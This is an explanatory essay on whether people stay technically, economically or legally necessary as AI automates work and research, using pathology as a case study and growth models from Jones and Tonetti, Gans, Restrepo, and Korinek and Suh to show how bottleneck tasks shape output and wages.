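# Whether Humans Remain Necessary in Automated Research and Economic Work

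## What it means for people to be necessary

Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine that then does it without help. It has gone on for centuries. Combine harvesters took over threshing, and software took over most of the work of typists and travel agents. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends automation to reading, writing, calculation and judgment, and so to scientific research and office jobs. Economists, AI researchers and lawyers all ask whether humans will remain necessary once machines can do most or all of this work, but they often misunderstand each other because "necessary" has several meanings. A hospital may need a doctor for any of three reasons, each of which can hold without the others: diagnoses would get worse without one, the doctor earns the hospital more than the salary costs, or the law requires a doctor's signature.

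### Tasks and jobs

A task is a distinct piece of work, such as writing a piece of code or running a laboratory assay. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does for one wage. For example, pathologists are doctors who diagnose disease from tissue and body fluids. O*NET's *Physicians, Pathologists*, an entry in a US government database of occupations, includes examining samples under a microscope, writing reports, explaining findings to surgeons and reading the current literature. A machine that reads slides without error automates one of these tasks. To automate the job, machines would have to do every task, or the hospital would have to give the remaining ones to someone else.

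Assistance means the pathologist still does the task, but does it better or faster with a machine's help. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI system. Their accuracy was 83.2% without it and 91.7% with it. Junior doctors gained 12.5 percentage points and senior doctors 4.4. The system replaced none of the pathologists, but a tool that narrows the gap between junior and senior doctors could still change how much seniority is worth.

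Most of the argument about jobs concerns cases where machines take over many of a job's tasks but not all of them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will spend the day on the other 10%. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, applies this idea to a lawyer whose software reviews routine documents. Legal work becomes cheaper and better, so clients may buy more of it, and lawyers may be as busy as ever with strategy and judgment. If clients instead want about as much legal work as before, firms need fewer lawyers. A company can cut much of its staff this way without any occupation disappearing. The economist Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, cites the technology company Block, whose co-founder Jack Dorsey announced a cut from 10,000 employees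 to fewer than 6,000 and attributed it to AI tools.

Wages and employment can move in opposite directions. In an example Gans borrows from David Autor and Neil Thompson, software removes the routine bookkeeping from an accounting clerk's day. The remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify for it, and pay can rise while the number of clerks falls. If software instead removes the hardest part of a job, more people qualify, and employment may rise while pay falls.

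Counting the tasks AI can do is therefore a poor way to predict what will happen to an occupation. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labor markets price jobs, not tasks, so the effect of AI on a job depends heavily on how costly it is to separate the job's tasks. In a Princeton talk, Garicano gave radiology as the standard example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, warned in 2016 that machines would displace radiologists, yet the specialty is now among the best paid and is hiring at record levels. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide the hard cases.

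### Three senses of "necessary"

People are *technically necessary* when output would fall or stop without them. They are *economically employed* when someone gains by paying them, whether or not output depends on them. They are *retained by rule or choice* when law, liability or preference keeps them in the process. Whether people are necessary can depend heavily on which of these is meant, as it does in pathology.

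The evidence on technical necessity is mixed and varies by task. *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI systems with 31 pathologists on cases from six countries. PathChat+, a system made for pathology, showed no statistically significant difference from specialist experts on four of six tasks. The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro on two tasks and GPT-5 on one; both are general-purpose models that have since been superseded. These results don't establish that the systems were as good as the experts, especially since the comparison with experts used at most 115 cases. When pathologists misjudged a growth, they tended to place it in a middle category, either "uncertain" or "in situ" (abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue). The AI systems more often mistook benign growths for malignant ones or the reverse, and PathChat+ never used the middle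 categories. Human pathologists also did part of the job for the systems by picking out the regions of each slide to examine in close-up.

Machines are closer to replacing people on narrower tasks. Xinhua's *AI as good as humans at predicting breast cancer outcomes* (2026) describes two Australian-led studies that used data from more than 5,600 patients to test software that counts the immune cells inside a breast tumor. The software's counts were not identical to the pathologists', but they carried similar information about how patients would fare, so a hospital would lose little by doing without a pathologist for that one measurement.

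If the remaining gaps closed and a machine matched the best pathologist on every diagnosis, pathologists would no longer be technically necessary for diagnosis, but they might well stay employed. *Physicians, Pathologists*, an Arizona State University careers page, puts their median annual earnings in the United States at $301,735 and projects growth from about 15,540 jobs in 2025 to 16,770 in 2035. The American Society for Clinical Pathology describes a widening gap between the demand for pathologists and the supply. Where there are more slides than pathologists can read, a capable machine could work through the backlog for some time before anyone lost a job. How long would depend on the machine's price, how much more testing doctors order when it gets cheaper, and which of a pathologist's other tasks still need a person.

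People can also be necessary because the law requires them. US laboratory rules, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), require a qualified individual to sign every tissue pathology report. If the signature is electronic, the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis must authorize it. Under the eCFR's *Standard; Technical supervisor qualifications*, a qualified individual is in most cases a licensed physician with board certification in anatomic pathology. Even a flawless machine could not lawfully issue the report by itself under the current rule. Some pathologists think there is a good reason for the rule. Marilyn Bui, quoted in the College of American Pathologists' notice *AI Tackles Pathology Report Complexity* (2026), argues that "accuracy alone is not enough", and that an AI system must also fit the way pathologists take responsibility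 for a diagnosis. The College is the profession's own association, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right.

These answers interact, which causes a good deal of confusion. The signature rule creates demand for people who can sign, so someone may have a job only because a rule requires a person. A $300,000 salary would look the same in the statistics whether it paid for a skill that no machine has or a license that no machine can hold. We therefore cannot tell from employment figures alone whether output needs people, or from a machine's test scores whether people will have jobs.

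A rule that protects one job does not necessarily protect the jobs around it. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can save the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. Cytology, the study of loose cells as in a Pap smear, is a possible example. Federal rules limit a person to 100 slides a day and require a technical supervisor to confirm the abnormal gynecologic ones, but they already allow automated screening devices. If machines took over all the screening, the supervisor would still have to confirm those slides, but the screeners could lose their jobs.

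Being technically necessary does not guarantee good pay. If almost anyone can do the one task that machines leave to people, production may depend on people even though each of them earns very little.

### Complements, substitutes and the labor share

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one readily makes up for less of the other, as with gas and electric heating. They are complements if neither is useful without the other, as with a car and its fuel. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how strongly buyers shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. Suppose machine work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work. If σ is 0.5, firms use roughly 5% more machine work relative to human work. The fall in price outweighs the rise in use, so machines' share of total spending on the two falls. If σ is 2, machine use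 rises by roughly 20% relative to human work, and machines' share of spending rises. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

The labor share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and other assets. The labor share doesn't measure how much income there is, so it can fall while workers' combined income rises. For example, if an economy's income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labor share falls from 60% to 40%, workers' combined income rises from 60 to 80.

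People who argue about whether AI "replaces" or "complements" workers are often both right, because one side is looking at single tasks and the other at how tasks combine. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models a machine and a person as perfect substitutes within a task, which firms give to whichever does it more cheaply, and models the tasks themselves as complements. For example, a machine that reads slides competes with the pathologist at that task, but by producing more readings it makes the pathologist's conversation with the surgeon more valuable. Labor's share of income falls when machines take over a new task. It tends to rise when machines merely get better at tasks they already do, since those tasks become cheaper and people's remaining tasks become the scarce ones. Economists call such a scarce task a bottleneck or weak link because it limits total output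 however much there is of everything else.

### Why research belongs beside ordinary work

Like other jobs, research is a bundle of tasks, but its results can make many other workers more productive. An engineer who designs a better thresher, for example, raises the output of every farm that adopts it. A change in who does research therefore affects far more people than the few who do it.

AI research and development is also unusual because it improves the machines that do the automating. Jones and Tonetti model a version of this loop for the whole economy, which they call a flywheel, in which automation yields more ideas and those ideas yield more automation. If AI systems do a large part of AI research, the loop could run much faster than it did when people had to supply each new design.

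Research also has weak links. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Whether AI can take over those decisions too is a question about technical necessity. The rule-bound sense of "necessary" applies less here than in a hospital, because AI research doesn't require a license the way practicing medicine does.

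### How complete automation would have to be

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a series of essays arguing that AI could speed up science and technology so much that this century becomes the most important in history. He then set out what he regarded as the weakest point in that case in *Weak point in "most important century"*. If AI could automate everything that scientific and technological progress requires, the dramatic acceleration would follow. If it could automate only 99%, the last 1% could hold back the rest, and growth would be far lower. For example, AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get regulatory clearance. Even with every human task automated, progress might have to wait for real-world experiments to finish.

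Karnofsky largely accepts this. He writes that a few tasks could stay with people, but that more than a small, limited set would slow things down a great deal. He replies, however, that the extreme automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that build more computers in space. Each of these helps make more of the others, so energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively while courts, restaurants and hospitals ran much as before.

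The reply reduces the number of activities that need automating, but those activities must still be automated fully, since a robot factory that waits on one human inspector has a bottleneck. Karnofsky concedes that he has not shown in detail how each step could run without people, and says only that he expects closer study to support him. His argument also concerns only technical necessity. Solar panel production could grow explosively whether or not anyone still paid pathologists or the law still required their signatures.

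### The main positions

How big an effect people expect from AI depends largely on how seriously they take weak links, which Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) identifies as the main source of disagreement between economists and AI researchers. Those who think people will soon be redundant expect automation to remove the weak links quickly. For example, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts economic growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner than Charles Jones does. Jones and Tonetti expect bottlenecks to keep human work important for decades. They project that annual growth will reach only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, and that growth will not explode until around 2060 even if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry. Others expect people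 to keep checking machines' work, because someone has to establish that it is correct and is what was wanted. Some expect people to remain because laws like the one on pathology reports will require them, or because customers will pay extra to deal with a person, which Garicano calls a "humanness premium".

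## How one unautomated task limits total output

How much one unautomated task limits total output depends on how easily other work can substitute for it and on what people do after machines take over the rest of their work. A short calculation can account for both factors. Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth use more detailed versions of this calculation, and much of their disagreement comes from using different inputs.

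### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Divide all the work in an economy into tasks that machines are about to take over and tasks that will stay with people. Call the amounts of work M and H. A common way to relate total output, Y, to these amounts is

Y^ρ = m·M^ρ + h·H^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weights m and h reflect how important each kind of work is. Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, because σ stays the same however much of each kind of work the economy uses. When σ is below 1, the exponent ρ is negative, and a very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero.

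In a competitive market, people and machines earn what their work adds to output. The share of income that goes to M works out as s = m·(M/Y)^ρ, and the rest, 1 − s = h·(H/Y)^ρ, goes to H. Now let machines do M for free, in unlimited amounts. M^ρ shrinks to zero, so the new output, Y′, depends on H alone: Y′^ρ = h·H^ρ. Dividing both sides by the old Y^ρ turns the right-hand side into 1 − s, and solving for the gain in output gives

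Y′/Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

The gain is finite even though M is infinite. Jones and Tonetti use this formula for their simplest estimates of what AI could do.

The formula holds H fixed, so it describes an economy in which the people who used to do M stay put and add nothing to the remaining tasks. Suppose instead that people did all the work at equal wages, so that a share s of them worked on M. If they all move to H and do it as well as the people already there, H grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Output grows by that factor too, on top of the earlier gain:

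Y′/Y = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Suppose a workshop has 100 employees, and 90 of them do tasks that become free. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is close to 0, every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. Output then stays the same if the 90 go home, because the other 10 work no faster than before, and rises tenfold if the 90 join them. If σ = 1/2, free work can partly replace human work, as when cheap laboratory tests let a doctor spend less time examining each patient. Output then rises tenfold if the 90 go home and 100-fold if they join the other 10.

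The tenfold limit is an instance of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. If that part takes 90% of the running time and becomes 10 times faster, the whole program runs 5.3 times faster. If it becomes 100 times faster, the program runs 9.2 times faster, and no number of processors can make the program more than 10 times faster.

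The table shows output as a multiple of its old level when tasks that earn 90% of income become free.

| σ | Workers stay put | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The same machines would produce very different results if σ were 0.2 than if it were 0.75. At σ = 1, the limit disappears. Reallocating workers multiplies every figure by ten, but it takes time, and some workers may be poorly suited to their new jobs. The middle column is probably more accurate for the first years after a breakthrough, and the right-hand column is an upper limit for the long run.

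People remain technically necessary in every row because, with σ below 1, output falls to zero if nobody does H. The same arithmetic makes it harder to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output, because ten times as much code doesn't necessarily produce ten times as much research.

Most of the evidence puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, well below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between machines and workers at about 0.3, and newer estimates that range from 0.4 to 0.7. When machines get cheaper, firms also automate more tasks, so machines and workers look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these estimates as upper limits on σ and use 0.3. They also note that information technology's share of US business income rose from about 3.7%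 to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0% even as computing power grew rapidly. If computing could readily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. But this evidence comes from machines that did narrow tasks, so it tells us less about machines that can read, write and plan.

### Cost disease and O-rings

The economist William Baumol described the same mechanism in the 1960s, using live music as an example. A string quartet takes four players as long to perform as it did in Mozart's day, while a factory worker now produces far more goods in an hour. Musicians will find other jobs unless their wages rise roughly in line with wages elsewhere, so concerts get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

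The production function illustrates the cost disease. Suppose σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1/2, workers do not move between tasks, and machines get 10 times better at tasks that earn 90% of income. Those tasks' share of income falls to 47%. If the machines get 100 times better, the share falls to 8%. Most of the income then goes to the tasks that have not improved, and further growth depends on improving them.

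Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is about the quality of work rather than its quantity. According to the blog Conversable Economist, Kremer drew partly on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after rubber seals called O-rings became brittle in the cold. The model multiplies together the quality levels of all the tasks. If each of ten tasks goes right 99% of the time, the product comes out right about 90% of the time. If one task drops to 50%, the product comes out right about 46% of the time, however many extra people the firm puts on the other nine.

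In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb add a limit on the worker's time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker divides the day equally among four tasks, the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. A machine that does one task as well as the worker did raises output 2.4-fold, because the other three now get a third of the day each instead of a quarter. Even a machine that does the task half as well raises output.

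The last task is much harder to automate. With the other three automated, the worker spends the whole day on it and does it four times as well as at the start, so a machine has to be more than four times as good as the worker originally was to take it over. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, since a better machine makes the remaining human task more valuable. They also conclude that indexes that add up the tasks AI could do will overstate job losses when tasks are complements. But an employer who gets 2.4 times as much output from each worker may still want fewer workers if customers don't buy much more.

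Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's idea to the whole economy. They treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, and ask why growth and capital's share of income stayed so steady for most of the twentieth century while machines took over so much work. Their explanation is that automating new tasks and improving the automation of old ones push capital's share in opposite directions, and the two effects can cancel out. They also show that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Their model takes the pace of automation as given and does not measure how much automation contributed to past growth.

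### What automation did for past growth

The National Bureau of Economic Research published *Past Automation and Future AI* as a working paper in November 2026, after several drafts whose numbers differed. In the March draft, which details the historical evidence, Jones and Tonetti try to explain growth in total factor productivity, the growth in output that additional workers, machines and buildings don't account for. This growth averaged 1.2% a year in US private business from 1950 to 2023.

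They start with a surprising result: the act of automating a task adds nothing to productivity. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so at that moment it saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. This gives

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

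The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any growth that has nothing to do with automation.

To use this equation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had automated each one at different dates. They call this a "heroic measurement". The answers imply that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

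As workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets more labor, and labor productivity rises by 1/(1 − σ) times the rate of automation. With σ = 0.3 and automation at 1.7% a year, that is 1.43 × 1.7%, or about 2.4% a year. Jones and Tonetti's measure of labor productivity, adjusted for labor's share of income, grew by only 2.3% a year, so subtracting the 2.4% leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. Machines therefore have to account for all the growth, which means they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

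Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth after 1950 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks. The tasks machines already did in 1950 would have become extremely cheap, but the remaining tasks would have limited total output.

The exact percentage is not very reliable, because it falls to 57% with σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% with σ = 0.5, which would mean that productivity shrank. The results depend even more on the ChatGPT estimates. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1. The data would then no longer show that machines improved much faster than people, although this could still be true.

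### Infinite software

Jones and Tonetti use the formula for workers who stay in their current work to estimate the gain if AI made software free and unlimited. Software is about 2% of US GDP. In slides from May 2026, Jones concludes that "we'd be just 2% richer with infinite software". That figure corresponds to σ = 1/2, and the gain would be about 0.9% at σ = 0.3 and 6% at σ = 0.75.

The calculation is a useful reminder that a revolution in one industry need not transform the whole economy, but it assumes that unlimited software would not speed up research or help automate anything else. Its 2% figure also roughly matches the size of the software publishing industry, which does not include programmers who work for banks or hospitals.

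Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work for free, and that this work accounts for a third of GDP. Output rises by just under 20% with σ = 0.3, compared with 50% in their January slides, which used σ = 0.5. Conversable Economist reports that, in a similar calculation in Jones's published essay, GDP rises by 19% when AI replaces half of all economic inputs.

All these figures assume that the displaced workers stay idle. If the freed third of the economy's resources went into the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 78% instead of just under a fifth. At 2% annual growth, the economy would take about 29 years to achieve the larger gain and about nine to achieve the smaller one. The actual gain would probably be somewhere in between, since some office workers could move into care, teaching or construction, but many would be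 less productive there, at least at first.

### Two simulated futures

Free software or free cognitive work would produce a one-time rise in output. To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti simulate how ideas and automation reinforce each other. In their model, the economy spends a fixed share of output on research, so rising output funds more ideas, which improve machines faster than they improve people. New ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, which counteracts acceleration.

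In one scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of the private business sector. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Jones's May slides give these results, with income compared to a path of steady 2% growth:

| Scenario and year | Annual growth | Income compared with trend |
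|---|---|---|
| AI continues the past, 2040 | 2.3% | 4% higher |
| AI continues the past, 2060 | 2.6% | 15% higher |
| AI continues the past, 2080 | 3.0% | 38% higher |
| Moore's Law Everywhere, 2030 | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| Moore's Law Everywhere, 2040 | 13.0% | 3.2 times |

By 2050, income in the faster scenario is more than 23 times its trend level. Growth in this scenario was much slower in the March draft, at 9.6% in 2040, and income was 7.4 times the trend by 2050. Even so, income became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth accelerates until the model no longer describes anything real.

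The dates in the faster scenario are not forecasts. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, more than twice the usual US rate, because it assumes the whole economy has behaved like the computer industry from the start. If that change began in 2030 instead, the dates would shift roughly a decade later. The scenario is most useful for showing how long weak links can delay explosive growth. Even with machines improving that fast, automating the last weak link takes about 40 years.

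Jones and Tonetti also model three ways automation could end: machines eventually do every task, 3% of tasks always need people, or the share that needs people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Their examples of work likely to need people for several decades include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. In the model, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task. If a few tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

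If AI continues past automation trends, a permanent human bottleneck makes almost no difference for the next 75 years, because machines still have so many other tasks to take over first. The bottleneck matters enormously in the long run.

The long-run predictions are also fragile. In the January draft, with σ at 0.5, growth in the main version of the model exploded after about 178 years. In the March draft, with σ at 0.3, growth rose very slowly toward 19% a year without exploding. The estimates of income in 2060 changed much less, from 19% above trend in January to 13% in March and 15% in May. So the model gives fairly stable estimates for the next few decades if AI continues past trends, but is little help in predicting what happens after that.

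### Whether the weak links can be bypassed

Coey, responding to the January draft, argues that its basic parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago and miss what is new about AI. In the model, ideas improve machines across all tasks together, but inventors have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks, where a solution is worth the most. Jones and Tonetti have a partial answer, because past inventors had the same incentive, and the historical rate of automation already reflects it. They also assume that the tasks machines take over tend to be those with high labor costs. But if AI makes research much cheaper, inventors could put more effort into the remaining bottlenecks than they ever have.

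Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model and letting their numbers grow as fast as companies invest in them. This would help only if digital workers could do the tasks that limit output. Software agents cannot rewire a building, for example, though they might help design a robot that can. A related complaint is that the model pools all ideas instead of treating AI research that improves AI separately. It therefore cannot show AI systems doing this research and making AI advance much faster than other technologies.

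I think Coey's most damaging point is that Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as substitutes within each task, so better machines never make people better at the work that remains. They chose the 0.5% rate of human improvement by introspection, to fit the low baseline they found. But people often use AI as an assistant. Pathologists, for example, diagnosed lung tissue more accurately with its help. If AI made nurses or electricians 3% more productive each year, the weak links would improve much faster than the model allows, even with people still doing the work.

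Bayesian Investor objects mainly to the assumed pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of task. The blog's author expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and thinks this expectation explains nearly all the disagreement about growth. On this view, the important bottlenecks will soon not be human, so σ, which measures how much human tasks limit the rest, hardly matters.

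This reasoning is sound if the robots arrive on time, but it depends almost entirely on that forecast. The forecast extrapolates from rapid progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones, and describes the remaining obstacles as mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Ordinary engineering can still take a long time when it involves building factories, making robots reliable and replacing equipment that works well enough.

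The best reply is that even rapid progress in AI may be slow to show up in the economy. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is more reasonable to expect, and note that even this would be massive. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Settling the argument about robots would therefore leave much of the wider disagreement unresolved.

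Bayesian Investor expects weak links to persist after 2030, but thinks they will be things like energy supply. Slow growth would not by itself prove that people were still technically necessary, since a shortage of electricity could limit output even if robots did all the work. Pascual Restrepo has modeled what human work would be worth in an economy where machines can do every bottleneck task.

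## What happens to human work when every bottleneck can be automated

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as knowing how to turn computing power into any kind of work that people do. He concludes that people would still work for pay and would together earn at least as much as they did before AGI, but their share of total income would shrink toward zero.

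### Bottleneck and supplementary work

In Restrepo's model, people and computers can do the same work. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the amount people do, Q is the compute (processing capacity) assigned to that work, and α is the compute it takes to match one unit of human work. An infinite α means that no machine can do the work at all. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, and that total compute grows without limit.

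The assumption that machines can do everything at some finite cost is bold. It covers physical work, so Q has to include energy as well as chips. It also covers medicine and therapy, where Restrepo argues that enough compute would make up for a missing human touch. In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that sport would lose its point without human athletes. They add that growth does not depend on whether machines can do everything, because they need only do a set of tasks sufficient for output to grow without limit.

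The marginal value of a kind of work is the extra output from one more unit of it. Restrepo calls the work a *bottleneck* if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of the work or its marginal value does too. Work is *supplementary* if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics, science and national security as bottlenecks. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

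This makes "bottleneck" a broader term than it sounds. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is constant, every task is a bottleneck, whatever the elasticity is, because a fixed amount of any kind of work keeps becoming more valuable as everything else expands. Work can be supplementary only if its value levels off as the economy grows. Restrepo's examples are guesses about which work will meet this condition.

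### Why pay follows the price of compute

Restrepo's proof that machines take over the bottlenecks has three steps:

1. Once machines can do every task at a finite cost, spreading compute across all the tasks makes output grow at least in proportion to compute. Output therefore grows without limit.
2. For each bottleneck, either the amount of work or its marginal value must then grow without limit. A fixed number of people cannot supply an unlimited amount, so if the amount grows, machines must be doing some of it.
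3. If the marginal value grows instead, it eventually exceeds the cost of the compute needed to do the work. Firms then gain by moving compute there from other uses.

People may go on doing bottleneck work alongside the machines, but growth no longer depends on them. A worker is now worth the compute that he or she saves:

pay = A × (compute needed to replace the worker),

where A is the value of one unit of compute. People choose the task that is most expensive for machines, since it pays best. People in supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than this formula gives, because otherwise firms would automate the work.

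If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes A × (Q + H), where H is the compute it would take to replace everyone. The labor share is H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows. If people stopped working, output would fall by the amount of their pay and then keep growing. So people remain employed but are no longer technically necessary in any important sense. Restrepo contrasts this with today, when "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse."

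The labor share could take a long time to become negligible. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 calculations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers combined. On those figures, all human brains together have thousands to millions of times more processing power than all computers. But he also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54 calculations a second.

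### A worked example

Suppose 100 people produce everything by doing paperwork and repairs, and daily output is the square root of paperwork times repairs. Without machines, 50 people do each job, output is √(50 × 50) = 50, and everyone earns 0.5.

Now suppose a machine needs one unit of compute to match a person's day of paperwork and four units to match a day of repairs. Machines produce one unit of output with the least compute by doing two days of paperwork and half a day of repairs, which yields √(2 × ½) = 1. That takes 2 + 2 = 4 units of compute, so each unit of compute is worth 0.25 units of output. A person who does repairs saves four units of compute a day and earns 4 × 0.25 = 1. A person who does paperwork saves one unit and earns 0.25, so everyone who can do repairs switches to them.

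| Compute | Output | Pay per person | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 250,100 | 1 | 0.04% |

The first 100 units of compute only free people from paperwork. Pay then doubles as repairs become scarce. Above 400 units, machines start doing repairs too, and pay stops rising, although output grows more than a thousandfold.

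If the 50 office workers cannot learn to do repairs, their pay eventually halves to 0.25, while the 50 repairers earn 1. Total wages still rise, from 50 to 62.5.

### How far wages can fall

Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level in an economy without AGI, whatever mix of skills people have. If a representative tenth of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as a tenth of the old workforce did. In a competitive economy, this move can't raise total output, so these workers must already contribute at least that much outside the zone. Since competitive pay equals what a worker adds to output, their wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

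The proof applies to total pay, not to any one person's, and it compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain from moving to full automation from today's partly automated economy. The paperwork-and-repairs economy shows how they could lose. Suppose compute has reached 10,000 units but nobody knows how to automate repairs. Repairs are then so scarce that everyone earns 5. When somebody finds a way to automate them for four units of compute, pay drops at once from 5 to 1, which is still twice the wage in a world without machines.

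Restrepo expects sudden drops like this if compute is plentiful but the know-how is missing. If compute is scarce instead, firms automate each task gradually, when it becomes worth the cost, and total wages rise throughout.

Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, but give reasons to think compute will often be the constraint. The performance per dollar of microprocessors improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013. They also cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that employing people would stay cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year. One of their examples of a stubborn problem was ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules on which the best AI score was then only 16%, but later models have scored far higher. Where know-how can advance that quickly, workers have more reason to fear a sudden drop.

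### Why wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assumes that machines can do steadily more complex tasks over time. In this model, wages depend on how fast investment proceeds relative to automation. Investment raises wages by supplying more machines, which makes human work relatively scarce, while automation lowers wages by crowding people into fewer tasks.

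If capital is measured so that one unit does as much as one worker, and there are ten units per worker, people lose their scarcity premium once machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's example, total wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. People are still needed for the last 9% of tasks even after their pay has collapsed, but they earn little because there are too many of them for the work that is left.

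Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

- **Past trends continue.** Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, not far from Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate of 1.7%. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising.
- **Full automation in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Growth eventually settles at 18% a year.
- **Full automation in five years.** The collapse comes after about three years.
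- **A burst of automation, then a long tail.** Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some remain out of reach, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up.

The collapse is consistent with Restrepo's wage floor, because in both models full automation leaves a worker earning the value of the machine capacity needed to replace them. The models differ in where workers start. Restrepo starts with no compute, while Korinek and Suh start with machines already doing 61% of tasks and people earning a premium for the rest. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply a wage of about 1.4 at the start and 0.5 after full automation, the same as in an economy with no automation. Restrepo's floor therefore holds exactly, but workers still lose almost two-thirds of their starting wage, and that loss matters more for people working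 today.

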